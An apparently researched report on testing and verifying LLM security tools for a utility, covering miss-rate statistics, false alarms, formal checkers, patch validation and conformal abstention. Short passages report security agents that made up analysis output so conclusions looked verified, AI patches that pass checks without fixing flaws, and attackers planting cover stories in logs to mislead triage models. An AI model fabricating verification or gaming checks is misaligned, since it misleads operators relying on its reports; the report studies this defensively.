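The two agents would have scored the same on a test that counted only detections. At the electricity company, the difference between them could determine whether the tool proposes isolating the right machine.

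Barbieri and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.8 once through the same test. It detected all five events in the Elastic and Splunk formats but only one in osquery. One run with five malicious events is weak evidence and doesn't show why the model missed the other four in osquery, but it gives the company good reason to test the tool separately on every kind of log it will read. Records from a substation controller differ from office records even more than the three formats differ from each other.

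### How many attacks a test needs

Suppose the company's test uses the right logs, fresh attacks and a correct answer key. If the tool catches every attack in the test, how rare can the company claim misses to be?

If the tool misses each attack with probability *p*, and one result doesn't affect another, its chance of catching all of *n* attacks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher miss rate would make a perfect result even less likely, so the tester can reject it with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately:

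highest plausible miss rate = 3 ÷ *n*

After 100 attacks without a miss, for example, the true miss rate could still be about 3%. The table shows how many attacks the company would need to support stricter claims, and how long it would take to collect them at 20 real attacks a day.

| Claim: the tool misses fewer than | Attacks needed, with no misses | Time at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 3 days |
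| 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 150 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 4 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 41 years |

A single miss invalidates the result. A test that allows for one miss needs about 4,740 attacks, or 237 days, to support the claim that the tool misses no more than 1 attack in 1,000. That claim is modest for a company that faces 7,300 attacks a year, since it still permits about seven misses annually. IEC 61508 sets far stricter failure rates.

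Current tools would fail long before these limits mattered. Gemini 4 missed about 31% of attacks in the triage study. A tool with that miss rate would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching 20 attacks in a row, so one day's attacks would almost certainly reveal its failures. Testing is therefore quite good at showing that a tool is bad, but it becomes slow and expensive when the aim is to prove that a good tool is reliable.

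The company can save time by planting simulated attacks, whose correct verdicts it knows. It could run 2,995 of them in a week. But the result would apply to simulated attacks, and real intruders may behave differently.

Repeating attacks does not help much either. If the company ran 100 attacks through the tool 30 times each, it would have 3,000 results but on only 100 different attacks. Real attacks can also repeat. If the 20 attacks a day came from four groups of intruders, each reusing one method, the company might get only about four independent trials a day. At that rate, 2,995 independent trials would take about two years.

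An average miss rate can also hide poor performance on the attacks that matter most. Suppose one real attack in 200 involves plant equipment. The company would see one every ten days and would need 82 years to collect 2,995 of them. It could show within months that the tool rarely misses attacks overall, but it would still know almost nothing about how often the tool misses attacks on the plant.

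### Why testing cannot prove very high reliability

Engineers met this limit long before LLMs, when aircraft makers began to rely on software to keep planes in the air. The usual target for such systems was no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, examined whether testing could demonstrate this. By the calculation above, one system would have to run without failing for about 3 billion hours, or more than 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running side by side would still need 34 years.

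Butler and Finelli also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Engineers could test each version for a reasonable time and multiply their failure rates only if the failures were unrelated. Two versions that each fail once in 1,000 cases would then fail together once in a million. Earlier experiments had found that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. To show that failures are unrelated, engineers would have to observe how often the versions fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

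The electricity company would face the same difficulty if it bought a second LLM and escalated any alert that either model found suspicious. The two models have probably learned from much of the same text, and both would read the same incomplete log. Twelve models all missed the same 107 medical questions, which suggests that shared errors are common, although a faulty answer key may account for some of the misses. A second model might well catch some extra attacks, but the company couldn't calculate how many by multiplying the two miss rates.

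Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Someone who knows only that a system has run for some time without failing should give it only about a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. After 150 days without a miss, then, the company should expect about even odds of at least one miss in the next 150.

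Someone who has strong evidence that the system is reliable before testing it can justify more confidence afterwards. Littlewood and Strigini considered sources of such evidence, including good development methods, experience with similar products and mathematical proof. They judged that all of these help, but that none could close the gap between what testing can show and a target as strict as one failure in a billion hours. This evidence is weaker still for an LLM, because nobody can read its triage rules from its weights.

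Neither paper rules out using tests to support more modest claims. For example, a company can find out in weeks whether its tool misses more or fewer attacks than its analysts do, if it can establish which alerts were real attacks.

### New models and attackers who adapt

These calculations assume that the system stays the same and that future inputs resemble those in the test. Engineers call the mix and frequency of inputs that a system receives in service its *operational profile*. Aircraft control software comes close to satisfying both assumptions, since its makers rarely change it and the weather does not change in response to its weaknesses.

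A defensive LLM tool meets neither. When the vendor replaces the model, evidence from the old model no longer counts directly, and the company has to retest. If the vendor replaced the model every 90 days, the company would see 1,800 real attacks between replacements. Even if the tool missed none of them, the company could not use them to show a miss rate below about 1 in 600. The GPT-5.6 results suggest that a model's behaviour can also change when its name does not, and the company might then not know to start counting again.

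Attackers deliberately change the operational profile. When the triage study tested cover stories on flash-lite, the share of attacks that got through more than doubled between the first attempt and the eighth, even though the model and the kind of attack stayed the same. A miss rate is therefore incomplete without the number of attempts.

More ordinary trials cannot solve this, because even a test with 30,000 past attacks may contain none that use next month's technique. The company could hire testers to search for weaknesses, and it is reassuring if skilled people with plenty of time find none. But that result supports a claim such as "five specialists found no way past the tool in two weeks", which cannot be converted into a probability that the next intruder will fail.

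### Why most escalations can be false alarms

A test can measure a tool's error rates accurately and still give a misleading impression of how the tool will perform in daily use. Suppose the electricity company's tool detects 95% of attacks and wrongly escalates 2% of the alerts caused by legitimate activity. Each day, it escalates 19 of the 20 real attacks and closes the other one. It also escalates about 40 of the 1,980 alerts caused by legitimate activity. The analysts therefore receive about 59 alerts a day, of which about a third are real attacks.

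In general, if *d* is the detection rate, *f* the rate of false alarms and *b* the base rate, the share of escalations that are real attacks is:

*d* × *b* ÷ (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

With the company's figures, this is 0.0095 ÷ (0.0095 + 0.0198), or 32%. The table applies the same tool to other base rates.

| Share of alerts that are real attacks | Share of escalations that are real attacks |
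|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 84% |
| 1 in 100 (the electricity company) | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |

Many tests contain roughly as many attacks as harmless cases, because testers want to study attacks. A vendor that ran such a test could truthfully report that 98% of its tool's escalations were correct. In a large security centre, where almost no alerts lead to a confirmed compromise, more than 99% of the same tool's escalations could be wrong.

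ARENA includes a small demonstration of this effect. Barbieri and colleagues repeated the three legitimate lookalike events up to four times and left the attack unchanged. The rule-based agents still detected everything, but the share of their detections that were malicious fell from 100% with no lookalikes to 62% with three and 29% with twelve.

Reducing false alarms raises the share of alarms that are real attacks much more than catching more attacks does. If the company's tool caught all 20 attacks, that share would still be only a third. Halving the false alarms would raise it to about half. Stefan Axelsson made the same argument about older detection software in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000).

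If only one escalation in three is a real attack, the tool may still be acceptable for triage. At half an hour each, reviewing the 59 alerts escalated each day takes about 29 hours, which requires four analysts instead of 125. The same rate is more worrying for containment, because the tool also proposes an action for every alert it escalates. About 40 of those proposals a day would target legitimate activity, and if analysts mistakenly approved one in 20 of them, the company would carry out two needless isolations a day.

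Because attacks are rare, the tool's detection rate is also harder to measure than its false alarm rate. If the company knew the truth about every alert from a single day, it could use the 1,980 caused by legitimate activity to narrow the false alarm rate to between about 1.4% and 2.7%. With only 20 attacks that day, it could narrow the detection rate only to between 75% and almost 100%.

Nobody checks the roughly 1,941 alerts a day that the tool closes, one of which is a real attack. Analysts could investigate a random 100 a day, but on average they would find a missed attack only once every 19 days. This would take 50 hours a day, more than the 29 hours they spend on the escalated alerts. After a year they would have found about 19 missed attacks, enough to show that the tool catches between 92% and 97% of attacks.

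## Which outputs can be checked before anyone acts on them?

Testing cannot show that the electricity company's tool will almost never make a serious mistake, but the company can check some outputs before acting on them. If a separate program can confirm that a proposed firewall rule leaves the plant protected, the model's general error rate matters much less.

### Certifying the checker instead of the model

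In a *generate-and-check* design, the model proposes an output and a separate program, the *checker*, accepts or rejects it. Only accepted outputs take effect. This works best where checking an answer is much easier than finding one, as with a sudoku that takes an hour to solve but a minute to check.

If the checker is correct, a poor model can waste time but cannot get a forbidden output past it. The company then needs to certify only the checker, which fits existing standards far better than an LLM does. A checker can be short and deterministic, like the few lines of code that enforce the list of protected equipment, and it stays the same when the vendor replaces the model.

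Masood and Nofal (2026), in *Can You Check That?*, wrote three such checkers for network management, each 28 to 49 lines long. One handles lists of requirements written in plain English. If a list states that Geneva both can and cannot reach a block of addresses, the checker finds the contradiction and rejects any answer that the list is consistent.

These checkers test a condition that every correct output must meet. If P means "the output is correct" and Q means "the output passes the check", then:

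P ⇒ Q

A failed check proves that the output is wrong, but the checker can miss errors. Masood and Nofal therefore measured how many of the accepted outputs were wrong.

| Task | What the checker tests | Accepted outputs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finding contradictory requirements | Whether the list both allows and forbids the same connection | 0% |
| Turning English requirements into network rules | Whether every address appears in the request, and whether the number of rules roughly matches it | 5.6% |
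| Turning log lines into templates | Whether the template can regenerate the original line | 14% to 30% |

The template check is weak because a template that is far too general can still regenerate the line. A vendor's claim to check every output therefore means little unless the vendor also describes the check and reports how often wrong outputs pass it.

The checker also has to run outside the model's control. Ding and colleagues describe security agents that called an analysis program and then misread or made up its output, so their conclusions looked verified when they were not.

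How much a checker can establish depends on the kind of output.

| What the checker can do | Example | What acceptance means |
|---|---|---|
| Prove the output against a specification | A firewall rule, or a proposal to isolate a machine | The stated property holds in every case that the specification covers |
| Run the output | A software patch, or a new detection rule | It worked on the inputs that somebody tried |
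| Corroborate the output | "This alert is malicious" | Other evidence agrees with it |

A single tool can produce all of these. The company's tool produces about 59 proposed containment actions and 1,941 closures every day. A checker can compare each proposed action with the list of protected equipment, but no checker can prove that the closures are right.

### Proof-carrying certificates

In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee developed *proof-carrying code*. A program arrives with a proof that it is safe to run, and the receiving computer checks the proof instead of trusting the sender. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) applies the idea to systems built around LLMs. Its proofs are in Lean, a programming language whose small core program, the *kernel*, checks every step.

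The electricity company could use such certificates for isolating machines:

1. Engineers write the rules as exact conditions. Before an isolation, the machine must be on the list of office computers, and the tool must have isolated fewer than five machines that day. Afterwards, only that machine may have lost its connection.
2. The model proposes an action in a fixed format, such as "isolate" followed by the machine's identifier.
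3. Ordinary software looks up the current state of the network and assembles a proof that this action, in this state, meets the conditions.
4. The kernel checks the proof. If any step fails, the action does not happen.
5. The software carries out the action, checks the condition on the result, and stores the certificate with a digital fingerprint of the model's output.

An auditor can later rerun the kernel, compare the fingerprint and confirm that the certificate matches the action, without the model's weights or instructions. The auditor also has Lean list every assumption behind the proof, because Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing part and continue as if it were there. Under Koomullil's rules, a certificate with such a gap or an undeclared assumption is invalid.

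Some things still require trust. Koomullil sorts the assumptions into four tiers: Lean's own logical axioms, standard mathematics that nobody has yet written in a suitable form, cryptographic assumptions, and judgements by people or machine-learning models. Further work could remove the mathematical and cryptographic assumptions, but not the judgements. The framework has five of these:

- A reworded text keeps its meaning.
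- A model correctly decides whether a document supports or contradicts a claim.
- Splitting an answer into separate claims leaves nothing out.
- The stated confidence in a step of reasoning is not too high.
- Repeated samples from a model are independent of each other.

A certificate for the tool's explanation of an alert would depend on some of these judgements, so it could be no more reliable than they are. A certificate for an action needs none of the five, but it still depends on the engineers' rules, the software that reports the network's state and the software that carries out the action. If the inventory lists a control-room server as an office computer, the kernel will accept a valid proof that the tool may isolate it.

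### A firewall rule for the plant

Network rules are well suited to proof because engineers can state exactly what the rules should do. Suppose the firewall between the company's buffer zone and the plant allows only two kinds of traffic. The plant's database can send measurements to a copy in the buffer zone, and engineers can log in to plant workstations through a gateway server, also in the buffer zone. An alert suggests that an intruder has taken over the gateway, and the model proposes a change to the firewall.

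The company requires that, after any change, no connection that starts on the office network can reach a controller and the database can still send its measurements.

| Proposed change | Controllers unreachable from the office? | Measurements still flow? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block all traffic between the buffer zone and the plant | Yes | No | Rejected |
| Block the gateway, and let engineers connect directly from the office until it is repaired | No | Yes | Rejected |
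| Block only connections from the gateway into the plant | Yes | Yes | Accepted |

With 65,536 office addresses, 256 controller addresses and 65,536 possible ports, there are about 1.1 trillion possible connections, too many to test one by one. A *network verifier* instead reads the configuration of every firewall and router and turns each rule into a logical statement about ranges of addresses and ports. A program called a solver then searches for any connection that would break a property. For the direct-access proposal, it would return an example, such as a connection from a billing laptop to a relay, and the model could use that example to correct its proposal. If the solver proves that no such connection exists, the property holds for all 1.1 trillion combinations.

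Hè (2026), in *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them*, argues for this division of labour in general. LLMs translate well between formats, but their errors compound over long chains of reasoning, so a solver should do the reasoning.

*Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (2025) describes a prototype with a similar division. The LLM only turns an administrator's request into a structured form, and ordinary code converts that into firewall commands. One check detects structural errors, and another blocks very broad rules, such as one allowing any computer to reach any other. A simulator built on Batfish, a tool for analysing network configurations, then checks the syntax and whether the rules refer to things that exist. These checks might not catch the direct-access proposal, which could be well formed and fairly specific, so the company would have to add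 its own two properties.

Even then, the proof applies to the verifier's model of the network, which may differ from the real network. Hè points out that Batfish relies on hand-written translations of each manufacturer's configuration language, and that a mistake in one of them affects every answer without warning.

In Hè's own system, TypoNet, an LLM writes rules that describe how the network behaves, and the system discards or repairs any rule that measurements and records contradict. On an emulated network, the finished rules matched 97.4% of the behaviour that the system had not seen before, compared with 41% without this step. The step also caught 48 of 50 deliberately wrong rules. A proof based on rules that are wrong 2.6% of the time still doesn't guarantee that the controllers are unreachable, so the company should also try some forbidden connections on the real network.

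### Patches that pass every test

For most software, nobody has written down everything the program should do, so a checker cannot prove that a patch is right, but it can run the patched program. The largest trial of this approach was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. In the final, systems from seven teams spent about 143 hours searching real open-source programs for flaws and trying to repair them without human help. The organisers had planted most of the flaws.

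According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the competition, a team could prove that a flaw existed by submitting an input that triggered it, usually by crashing the program. A patch had to remove the flaw and keep the program working as before. The organisers ran each patch against the triggering inputs from all seven teams, so a patch that blocked only its own team's input could fail. They also checked the patches by hand after the competition ended (*PatchIsland*, 2026). The penalty for wrong submissions was small. A team that was right only half the time on a project lost 6% of its points for that project.

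DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and provided 11 patches for such flaws. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched.

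To see how much the automatic checks missed, Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simpler coding agents that used AI models from 2025. Security experts then reviewed every patch that had passed the automatic checks and found that 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other were wrong. Among the more accurate finalists, 16% to 21% of patches were wrong.

Some patches capped the number of times a loop could repeat without fixing the mistake that made it endless. Another patch stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Another removed a line that freed memory and introduced a new fault by doing so.

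*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) explains why such patches get through. Checkers usually replay the original attack and run the project's existing tests, and sometimes they also try many variations of the attack automatically. A patch can pass all of these checks while the flaw remains reachable by a route that nobody tried.

Newer models have reduced the problem but not removed it. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) gave three Claude models 112 past bugs from 84 projects to patch. They checked each patch against the input that had triggered the bug, then against the tests the project's developers had written for their own fix.

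| Model | Patches that stop the known crash | Patches that pass the developers' tests | Crash-stopping patches that fail those tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

A patch that fails the developers' tests may still be secure. In one example, a function in the programming language PHP crashed when it received a number and a list. A patch could stop the crash by rejecting mixed inputs, but PHP is supposed to accept a number together with text that contains a number. The patch would fix the vulnerability but break programs that rely on such inputs. If the electricity company patched its measurement database in the same way, readings from an older substation could silently disappear.

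Checking can also reject good patches. In one of Le and colleagues' runs, tests the agent wrote clashed with the developers' tests in about 32% of cases, which can make a correct patch count as a failure.

Running more tests finds more errors, but somebody still has to decide what the right behaviour is. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) discusses an audit of 877 apparently successful patches for ordinary software problems. Running all of the developers' tests showed that 68 were wrong. Automatically comparing each patched program with the developers' own repair flagged 260 patches that behaved differently, including 215 that the extra tests had missed. Reviewers examined 77 of the flagged patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and four right, but could not decide about the other 51.

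Another approach is to attack the patched program. In *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026), one agent writes a patch and another searches for a new way to exploit the same flaw. The second agent succeeded in 41% of runs after the patch had already blocked the original attack. The patch then had to block each successful exploit as well. The final patches blocked 84.7% of separate attacks that neither agent had seen, compared with 78.1% for patches written in a single pass.

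Human programmers make the same kind of mistake. Iranmanesh and colleagues describe a library that unpacks archives and must keep every file inside a target folder. In 2016 its maintainers added a check that each file's path began with the folder's path. A file bound for a neighbouring folder called "target_EVIL" passed the check, because that path also begins with "target". The maintainers fixed the flaw more than nine years later. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated repair, cites an earlier finding that about 12% of security patches are defective, with 7% not fully fixing the flaw and 5% introducing a new one. That rate is probably a fairer standard for LLMs than perfection, though the studies measured defects differently.

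An attack that fails after a patch may have failed only because the test setup broke. To guard against this, *The History Is the Detector* (2026) requires the attack to work on the original program, fail after the patch, and work again when the patch is removed. All 23 patches in its small trial passed, but the results came from the agent's own record, and nobody reran the attacks to check it.

### Verdicts that can only be corroborated

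When the company's tool closes an alert, it has classified the activity as legitimate. No specification defines legitimate activity, and nobody can test the verdict by running it, so a checker can only look for evidence that supports or contradicts it.

Citations are the easiest output to check. The company can require the tool to cite the log records behind each verdict, and use ordinary code to confirm that those records exist, match the quotations, and concern the right machine and time. This catches invented evidence, but it would not have caught any of the attacks that models missed in the triage study, because those models cited only real events.

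*Retrieval* helps more because it brings in facts from outside the log, such as a public list of vulnerabilities or the maintenance schedule, which could show that a claim of "relay maintenance" is false. A missing entry is a good reason to escalate, though it doesn't prove an attack, since engineers sometimes forget to record urgent work.

A checker should also look for evidence against a verdict. Documents can support nine of an answer's claims well while one contradicts the tenth, which may be the most important. Koomullil describes a check that splits an answer into claims and uses a model to judge whether each retrieved document supports or contradicts them. The check blocks the answer if documents contradict too much of it, even if other documents support the same claims.

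On a set of general-knowledge questions, this check blocked every answer with a planted contradiction, along with 6.4% of the sound answers. A simpler check based on similar wording had to block at least 26.6% of sound answers to catch every contradiction. At the electricity company, a 6.4% rate would send about 124 closed alerts a day back to the analysts, adding 62 hours of work to the 29 they already spend on escalated alerts. Security logs may also give quite different results from general-knowledge questions.

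This kind of check cannot help when the documents themselves are wrong, so the company should give explanations in the log less weight than records that an intruder cannot easily change, such as those on a separate system.

#### Review by a second model

A vendor may offer a second LLM to review the verdicts of the first. The benefit depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. Suppose the company's tool closes one alert a day that was a real attack, and every closed alert is then read by a second model that also misses one attack in 20.

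| Share of the tool's misses that the second model also misses | Attacks that both miss |
|---|---|
| 5% (unrelated errors) | One every 20 days |
| 50% | One every two days |
| 100% | One a day |

The company can find out which row applies only by testing the second model on attacks the first one missed. A year of random checks would give it about 19 such attacks, enough to distinguish 5% from 50% but not 5% from 15%.

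The available evidence, including the medical questions that twelve models all missed, suggests that different models' errors overlap a good deal. Masood and Nofal had seven small models vote on 500 telecommunications questions, for which they had no checker. A larger model answered the 16% of questions on which the vote was not decisive enough.

The combined system got 78.2% right, only one question more than the best small model. The larger model alone got 84.2%. Shared errors probably limited the combined system's accuracy, because a vote looks decisive when several models choose the same wrong answer. The weaker models may also have outvoted the best one, and larger models might do better.

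The AI Cyber Challenge also included 13 reports of possible flaws, eight of which were real. According to Zhang and colleagues, two of the teams that relied mainly on an LLM's judgement classified ten and nine of the reports correctly. Calling every report real would have got eight right. Thirteen reports are too few for firm conclusions, but these scores are not encouraging for using an LLM to judge reports when there is no test to run.

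If a second model checks the first model's output against the same log, false explanations that an attacker planted in the log can mislead both models. Giving the second model information that the first lacked, such as the maintenance schedule, will probably help more than choosing one from a different vendor.

### When the specification is wrong

The most serious objection to formal proof is that it shows only that a system meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) gives the example of a service whose specification is to read a line of input and execute it. Engineers can prove that the service does this, even though it would let an attacker run their own commands.

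The firewall example has a similar gap. The company's rule forbids any connection from the office to a controller, but an intruder can log in to a server in the buffer zone and open a new connection from there. The firewalls may allow each of these connections, so the verifier can correctly report no violation while the intruder reaches the plant. The verifier would also miss a route through a contractor's modem that appears in no configuration file.

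Koomullil tested what happens when rules are incomplete. The test used 18 unsafe file operations, such as deleting other people's files, and a gate based on formal rules blocked 12 of them. Five of the six it allowed were deletions within the permitted number. The sixth moved a recently changed file, and the rule for moving files did not mention a file's age. The gate applied its rules correctly, but a third of the unsafe operations went ahead because no rule prohibited them.

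Translation can introduce further errors. If engineers write their requirements in English and an LLM turns them into formal rules, the verifier may prove the wrong thing. Suppose the request lets engineers reach the controllers "during maintenance", and the model omits those two words. Every address in the rule still appears in the request, and the number of rules is right, so a check like Masood and Nofal's would accept it. The verifier would prove that the network satisfies a rule allowing access at all hours. Somebody who understands the plant should therefore read and approve the formal rules, especially if the same model also writes the firewall changes.

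A specification doesn't have to be complete to be useful. The company cannot define an attack, but it can require that the tool never disconnect a machine at level 2 or below. An engineer can understand that rule at once, and ordinary code can enforce it even if the model has misread the alert or been manipulated by an intruder. Such rules can prevent some of the worst actions without proof that the model's judgement is sound.

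The Koomullil experiment supports this reply too. A conventional list of forbidden commands blocked only five of the 18 unsafe operations. The formal gate didn't block any of six legitimate operations, and the engineers could see from the misses exactly which rules to extend.

A narrow rule still depends on accurate data about the machines it protects. The company can reduce this dependence by listing the machines that the tool may isolate, instead of those it may not, so that the tool cannot isolate an unregistered laptop. But the rule will also stop the tool from isolating an operator's workstation when an intruder controls it, and the company would need a person to handle those cases quickly.

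The reply doesn't work for missed attacks. A rule about isolation only limits the actions the tool takes, so the tool that closes all 2,000 alerts unread would never break the rule, even if it missed an attack.

### What AI-written proofs change about cost

Until recently, cost limited formal proof to a few small and very important programs. One is seL4, the core of an operating system, released in 2009. According to the National Academies, it had 10,000 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof. The proofs have since grown to more than a million lines, most of them written by hand. Most people who did such work had or were studying for a doctorate in a related field.

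Large companies have found formal verification worthwhile for security software that many people depend on. In early 2024, Amazon Web Services replaced the program that decides who may access its customers' data and computers with a formally verified version. The new version handles more than a billion requests a second and answers three times faster than the old one.

LLMs can now write long formal proofs of difficult mathematics, and the same technique should make proofs about software much easier to produce. Proof is ideal for the generate-and-check design because the proof checker's kernel rejects a flawed proof whoever wrote it, so an unreliable author only wastes time.

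Deciding what to prove and describing the real equipment accurately will probably remain expensive. Hè reports that building TypoNet's description of a network took three hours and $18.60, with the LLM writing 121 of the 128 rules. But the first drafts were poor: testing them against evidence produced 214 counterexamples, and the average rule went through almost three rounds of testing. A utility would also have to collect that evidence, which could easily cost more than the model.

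A mathematical theorem is usually short to state, and experts agree on what it means, whereas a plant's requirements are longer and change whenever somebody installs new equipment. Making proofs easier to produce therefore helps most with properties that many operators share. For example, almost every utility wants its controllers to be unreachable from its office network. An industry group could write that property once and have specialists review it, and each company would then supply an accurate description of its own network.

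## Can a tool be made to abstain when it is likely to be wrong?

No checker can prove that a closed alert was harmless, but the electricity company could let its tool decide only the cases it will probably get right. The tool would refer the other cases elsewhere instead of giving or carrying out an answer, which is called *abstention*. Abstention requires a score that is usually lower for wrong answers than for right ones, and a threshold below which the tool abstains.

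A model's stated confidence is often a poor score for deciding when it should abstain. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) found that open models reported average confidence of 74% to 97% on tasks where their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%.

### Comparing the model's own predictions

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, based their score on how well the model agrees with itself. Their system plans the recovery from an attack one action at a time:

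1. The model reads the logs, a description of the network and the actions taken so far, and proposes N possible next actions.
2. For each proposal, it predicts how many further actions the recovery would then need.
3. If the predictions are close together, the system chooses the action with the shortest predicted recovery.
4. If they are not, the system abstains and seeks feedback on the action it would have chosen. An expert can give this feedback, or the system can try the action in a *digital twin*, a virtual copy of the network where mistakes do no harm.
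5. The system adds the feedback to the model's input, and the model proposes N new actions. This continues until a set of proposals passes or somebody stops the process.

If T₁ to T_N are the predictions and T̄ is their average, the score is:

consistency = exp(−(β ÷ N) × [(T₁ − T̄)² + … + (T_N − T̄)²])

The result is 1 when all the predictions match and falls towards 0 as they spread out. The constant β determines how quickly it falls. Hammar and colleagues used three proposals, a β of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.9.

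| Predictions | Average | Sum of squared differences | Consistency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 2 | exp(−0.6) = 0.55 | Abstain |
| 5, 5, 6 | 5.33 | 0.67 | exp(−0.2) = 0.82 | Abstain |
| 5, 5, 5.5 | 5.17 | 0.17 | exp(−0.05) = 0.95 | Act |

This threshold is strict. If the model predicts only whole numbers, all three predictions have to be identical to meet it. The paper's example of similar predictions, 10, 12 and 11, scores 0.55 and would fail.

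The score compares the predictions, not the actions. Isolating a database server and blocking an attacker's address are quite different, but they count as consistent if the model predicts five more actions after either. The same model also makes all the predictions, so if its assessment of the attack is wrong, they may match and still be useless.

### Setting the threshold

The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a family of statistical methods that use past cases to limit how often future errors get through. To let through at most 5% of wrong proposals, with 100 past cases to learn from, the steps are:

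1. Collect 100 sets of proposals in which the action the system would choose is wrong. Hammar and colleagues call an action "hallucinated" if it doesn't shorten the expected recovery. This is broader than the usual meaning, since it includes shutting down a real machine that has nothing to do with the attack.
2. Calculate the consistency of each set and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply 101, one more than the number of cases, by 95% and round up. The result is 96.
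4. Use the 96th score as the threshold, and act only on sets that score higher.

If a new wrong proposal comes from the same source as the 100 old ones, it is equally likely to fall into any of 101 positions in the ranking. Five of those positions are above the 96th score, so the new proposal has a 5 in 101 chance of passing, just under 5%.

This argument works for any score, including a bad one. But if wrong proposals often score as high as right ones, the threshold has to be so high that the tool abstains from most of its good actions too.

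### The experiment

Hammar and colleagues tested the system on logs from 25 incidents in four public datasets and calibrated it on 100 wrong proposals. They used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that they had trained on past incidents. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) describes their earlier method, which the model came from. That method reduces hallucination by planning for longer instead of by abstaining.

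The new system needed 12.02 actions on average to recover from an incident, compared with 16.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three much larger models. Its hallucination rate was 0.02 with abstention and 0.06 without it. The system requested feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests were unnecessary.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The datasets contained no response plans, so the researchers wrote the correct ones by hand from records of each attack. They also judged by hand which calibration proposals were wrong, and other specialists might have judged differently. Counting actions gives unplugging a cable the same weight as rebuilding a server. The larger models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

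The feedback was also more detailed than a digital twin normally provides, because it explained in writing why an action would or would not work. The larger models seem to have worked without this feedback. Finally, the incidents took place on ordinary Windows and Linux machines, so the results may not carry over to plant equipment.

### Three error rates that are easy to confuse

The conformal threshold limits the chance that the system acts when its proposal is wrong. An operator is more likely to want to know the chance that an executed action is wrong, which also depends on the share of all proposals that are wrong. The table shows what happens to 1,000 proposals when the system executes 5% of the wrong ones and 70% of the right ones.

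| | If 40% of proposals are wrong | If 90% of proposals are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals that pass | 20 of 400 | 45 of 900 |
| Right proposals that pass | 420 of 600 | 70 of 100 |
| Chance of acting when the proposal is wrong | 5% | 5% |
| Share of all proposals that lead to a wrong action | 2% | 4.5% |
| Share of executed actions that are wrong | 4.5% | 39% |

The guarantee holds in both columns, but few operators would accept the second system. At the electricity company, the tool proposes 59 containment actions a day, and about 40 of them target legitimate activity. At the same pass rates, two of those 40 and about 13 of the other 19 would go ahead, so 13% of the executed actions would be wrong.

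The guarantee also covers only one set of proposals, but the system keeps generating new sets until one passes. If every set were wrong and the feedback didn't help, the chance that at least one of ten independent sets passed would be 40%. Hammar and colleagues prove that the process eventually settles on the best action, but their proof assumes that the model learns from feedback in a statistically ideal way and that the feedback is accurate on average.

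If 6% of first proposals are wrong and 5% of those pass, 0.3% of steps should end in a wrong action at the first attempt. The paper's measured rate was 2%, and later attempts probably account for some of the difference.

#### Bounds that a useless tool can meet

Many conformal methods limit the share of all cases that end in a wrong action. A tool can meet that limit by always abstaining. In *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, Li (2026) shows that meeting the limit can be misleading in practice. Li asked six LLMs to name the attack technique behind alerts from three datasets, and set the limit at 5% of all alerts labelled wrongly.

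On average, 3.6% of the labels the models gave were wrong. But on one dataset, Gemma-2 labelled only 9.9% of the alerts and got 36.3% of those wrong. It still met the limit because these errors amounted to 3.6% of all the alerts.

Li's remedy is to also require the tool to label a minimum share of alerts. If at most 5% of all alerts may get a wrong label and the tool must label at least 80% of alerts, then at most 6.25% of its labels (5 ÷ 80) can be wrong. With a minimum of 50%, 16 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset qualified. Conventional machine-learning classifiers with the same abstention rule did about as well as the LLMs.

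The study used only alerts from known attacks, so it can't show how often a model would dismiss an attack as harmless. It also covered only a few attack techniques, and models may confuse similar techniques more often when there are hundreds to choose from.

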